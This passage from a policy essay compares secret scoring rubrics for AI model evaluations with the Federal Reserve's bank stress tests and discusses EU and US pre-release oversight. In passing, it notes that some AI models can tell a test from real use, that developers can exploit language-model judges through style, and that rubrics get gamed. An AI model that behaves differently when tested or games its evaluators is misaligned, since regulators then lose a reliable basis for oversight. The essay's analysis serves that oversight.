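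That loss could still matter in court. Model A from the first worked example scores 81 under one set of weights and 72 under the other, with a pass mark of 75. If a coin toss selects the second set, the developer can confirm every step of the calculation and still complain that the model failed by chance, which is a poor reason for keeping a product off the market. If the regulator would be willing to defend each set of weights on its own, it can answer that the model failed because it scored only 60 on avoidance of sabotage, and that the developer knew this weakness might be decisive. The regulator shouldn't offer a fresh draw on appeal, since that would raise model A's chance of passing from one half to three quarters without any improvement in the model.

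Barr proposed instead that the Fed keep the models secret but stop using the stress test to set capital requirements. Published regulations would set the buffers, and the Fed would use the test to look for weaknesses, setting individual requirements only in exceptional cases. He argued that this would remove the legal reason for publishing the models. He conceded that requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely. According to Banking Dive, the Bank Policy Institute replied that his plan would abandon the move towards transparency.

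An AI regulator could divide the work in a similar way. A poor result on a secret test would lead to an investigation, and the regulator would base any penalty on evidence it could show the developer, such as transcripts of the model helping with an attack. The developer could contest that evidence without learning the rubric. This is less useful if the investigation delays a release for months, because the secret score has then caused most of the harm to the developer before the regulator gives a reason.

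### AI rules in late 2026

In the EU, developers do most of the scoring themselves. Companies can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories commit to rigorous evaluations with reproducible results. They report their methods and results to the EU's AI Office, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The public may get only a summary, from which the developer can remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

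Under this system, the developer chooses the scoring function, so the function can hardly be secret from the developer. The risk is that the developer chooses a lenient one, and the AI Office needs enough detail to notice.

The European Commission could use secret scoring in its own tests of AI models. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't explicitly give developers a right to see a rubric before such a test. But the Commission has to share its preliminary findings and hear the developer before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the decision. The Commission could therefore probably keep a rubric secret until the test was over, but it would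 have trouble withholding the rubric from a developer it wanted to fine based on the score.

Much less is public about the US system. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the system amounts to licensing in practice.

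In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials use a fixed scoring function, judge each model case by case or do something in between. Nor do they know how a developer might challenge the outcome. The developers involved may know more, but a smaller company preparing its first powerful model would have no obvious way to find out what the government expects. On the evidence available, the administration gives the public less notice than the Fed did before the banks sued, when an outline of the Fed's method was public.

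### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

The Fed's models use numbers that banks must report and the Fed checks. If the data on a portfolio are too poor to use, the Fed assumes a high loss rate, so a bank gains nothing by sending bad data. Nor can a bank lower its projected losses by describing its loans in a confident tone. But style can sway a language-model judge, so publishing the judge gives firms more to exploit than publishing a regression does.

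A mortgage also behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, while some AI models can often tell a test from real use. The Fed can take a snapshot of a loan portfolio and be fairly sure what it has tested, but a company that runs its model on its own servers can change the model the day after the evaluation.

The Fed can fit its models to decades of data on defaults, and a real recession eventually shows how good the models were. In an appeal, a bank can cite what happened to similar loans in 2008. An AI evaluator testing for sabotage has no comparable record, so a developer and a regulator who disagree about a score may have to rely on another judge's opinion.

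A small scoring error can also do more harm to an AI developer than to a bank. In the stress test it makes a bank hold slightly too much capital, but near a pass mark it can block an entire release. Delay also does more harm to the developer. The Fed's 15 days for requesting reconsideration would use up half of the 30-day period in the US framework before anyone had considered the request.

The Fed took eleven months to turn its proposal into final rules. In about the same time, Artificial Analysis released nine versions of its Intelligence Index. An AI regulator that had to consult at the Fed's pace before every material change would spend much of its time scoring new models with rubrics that developers had already learned to beat.
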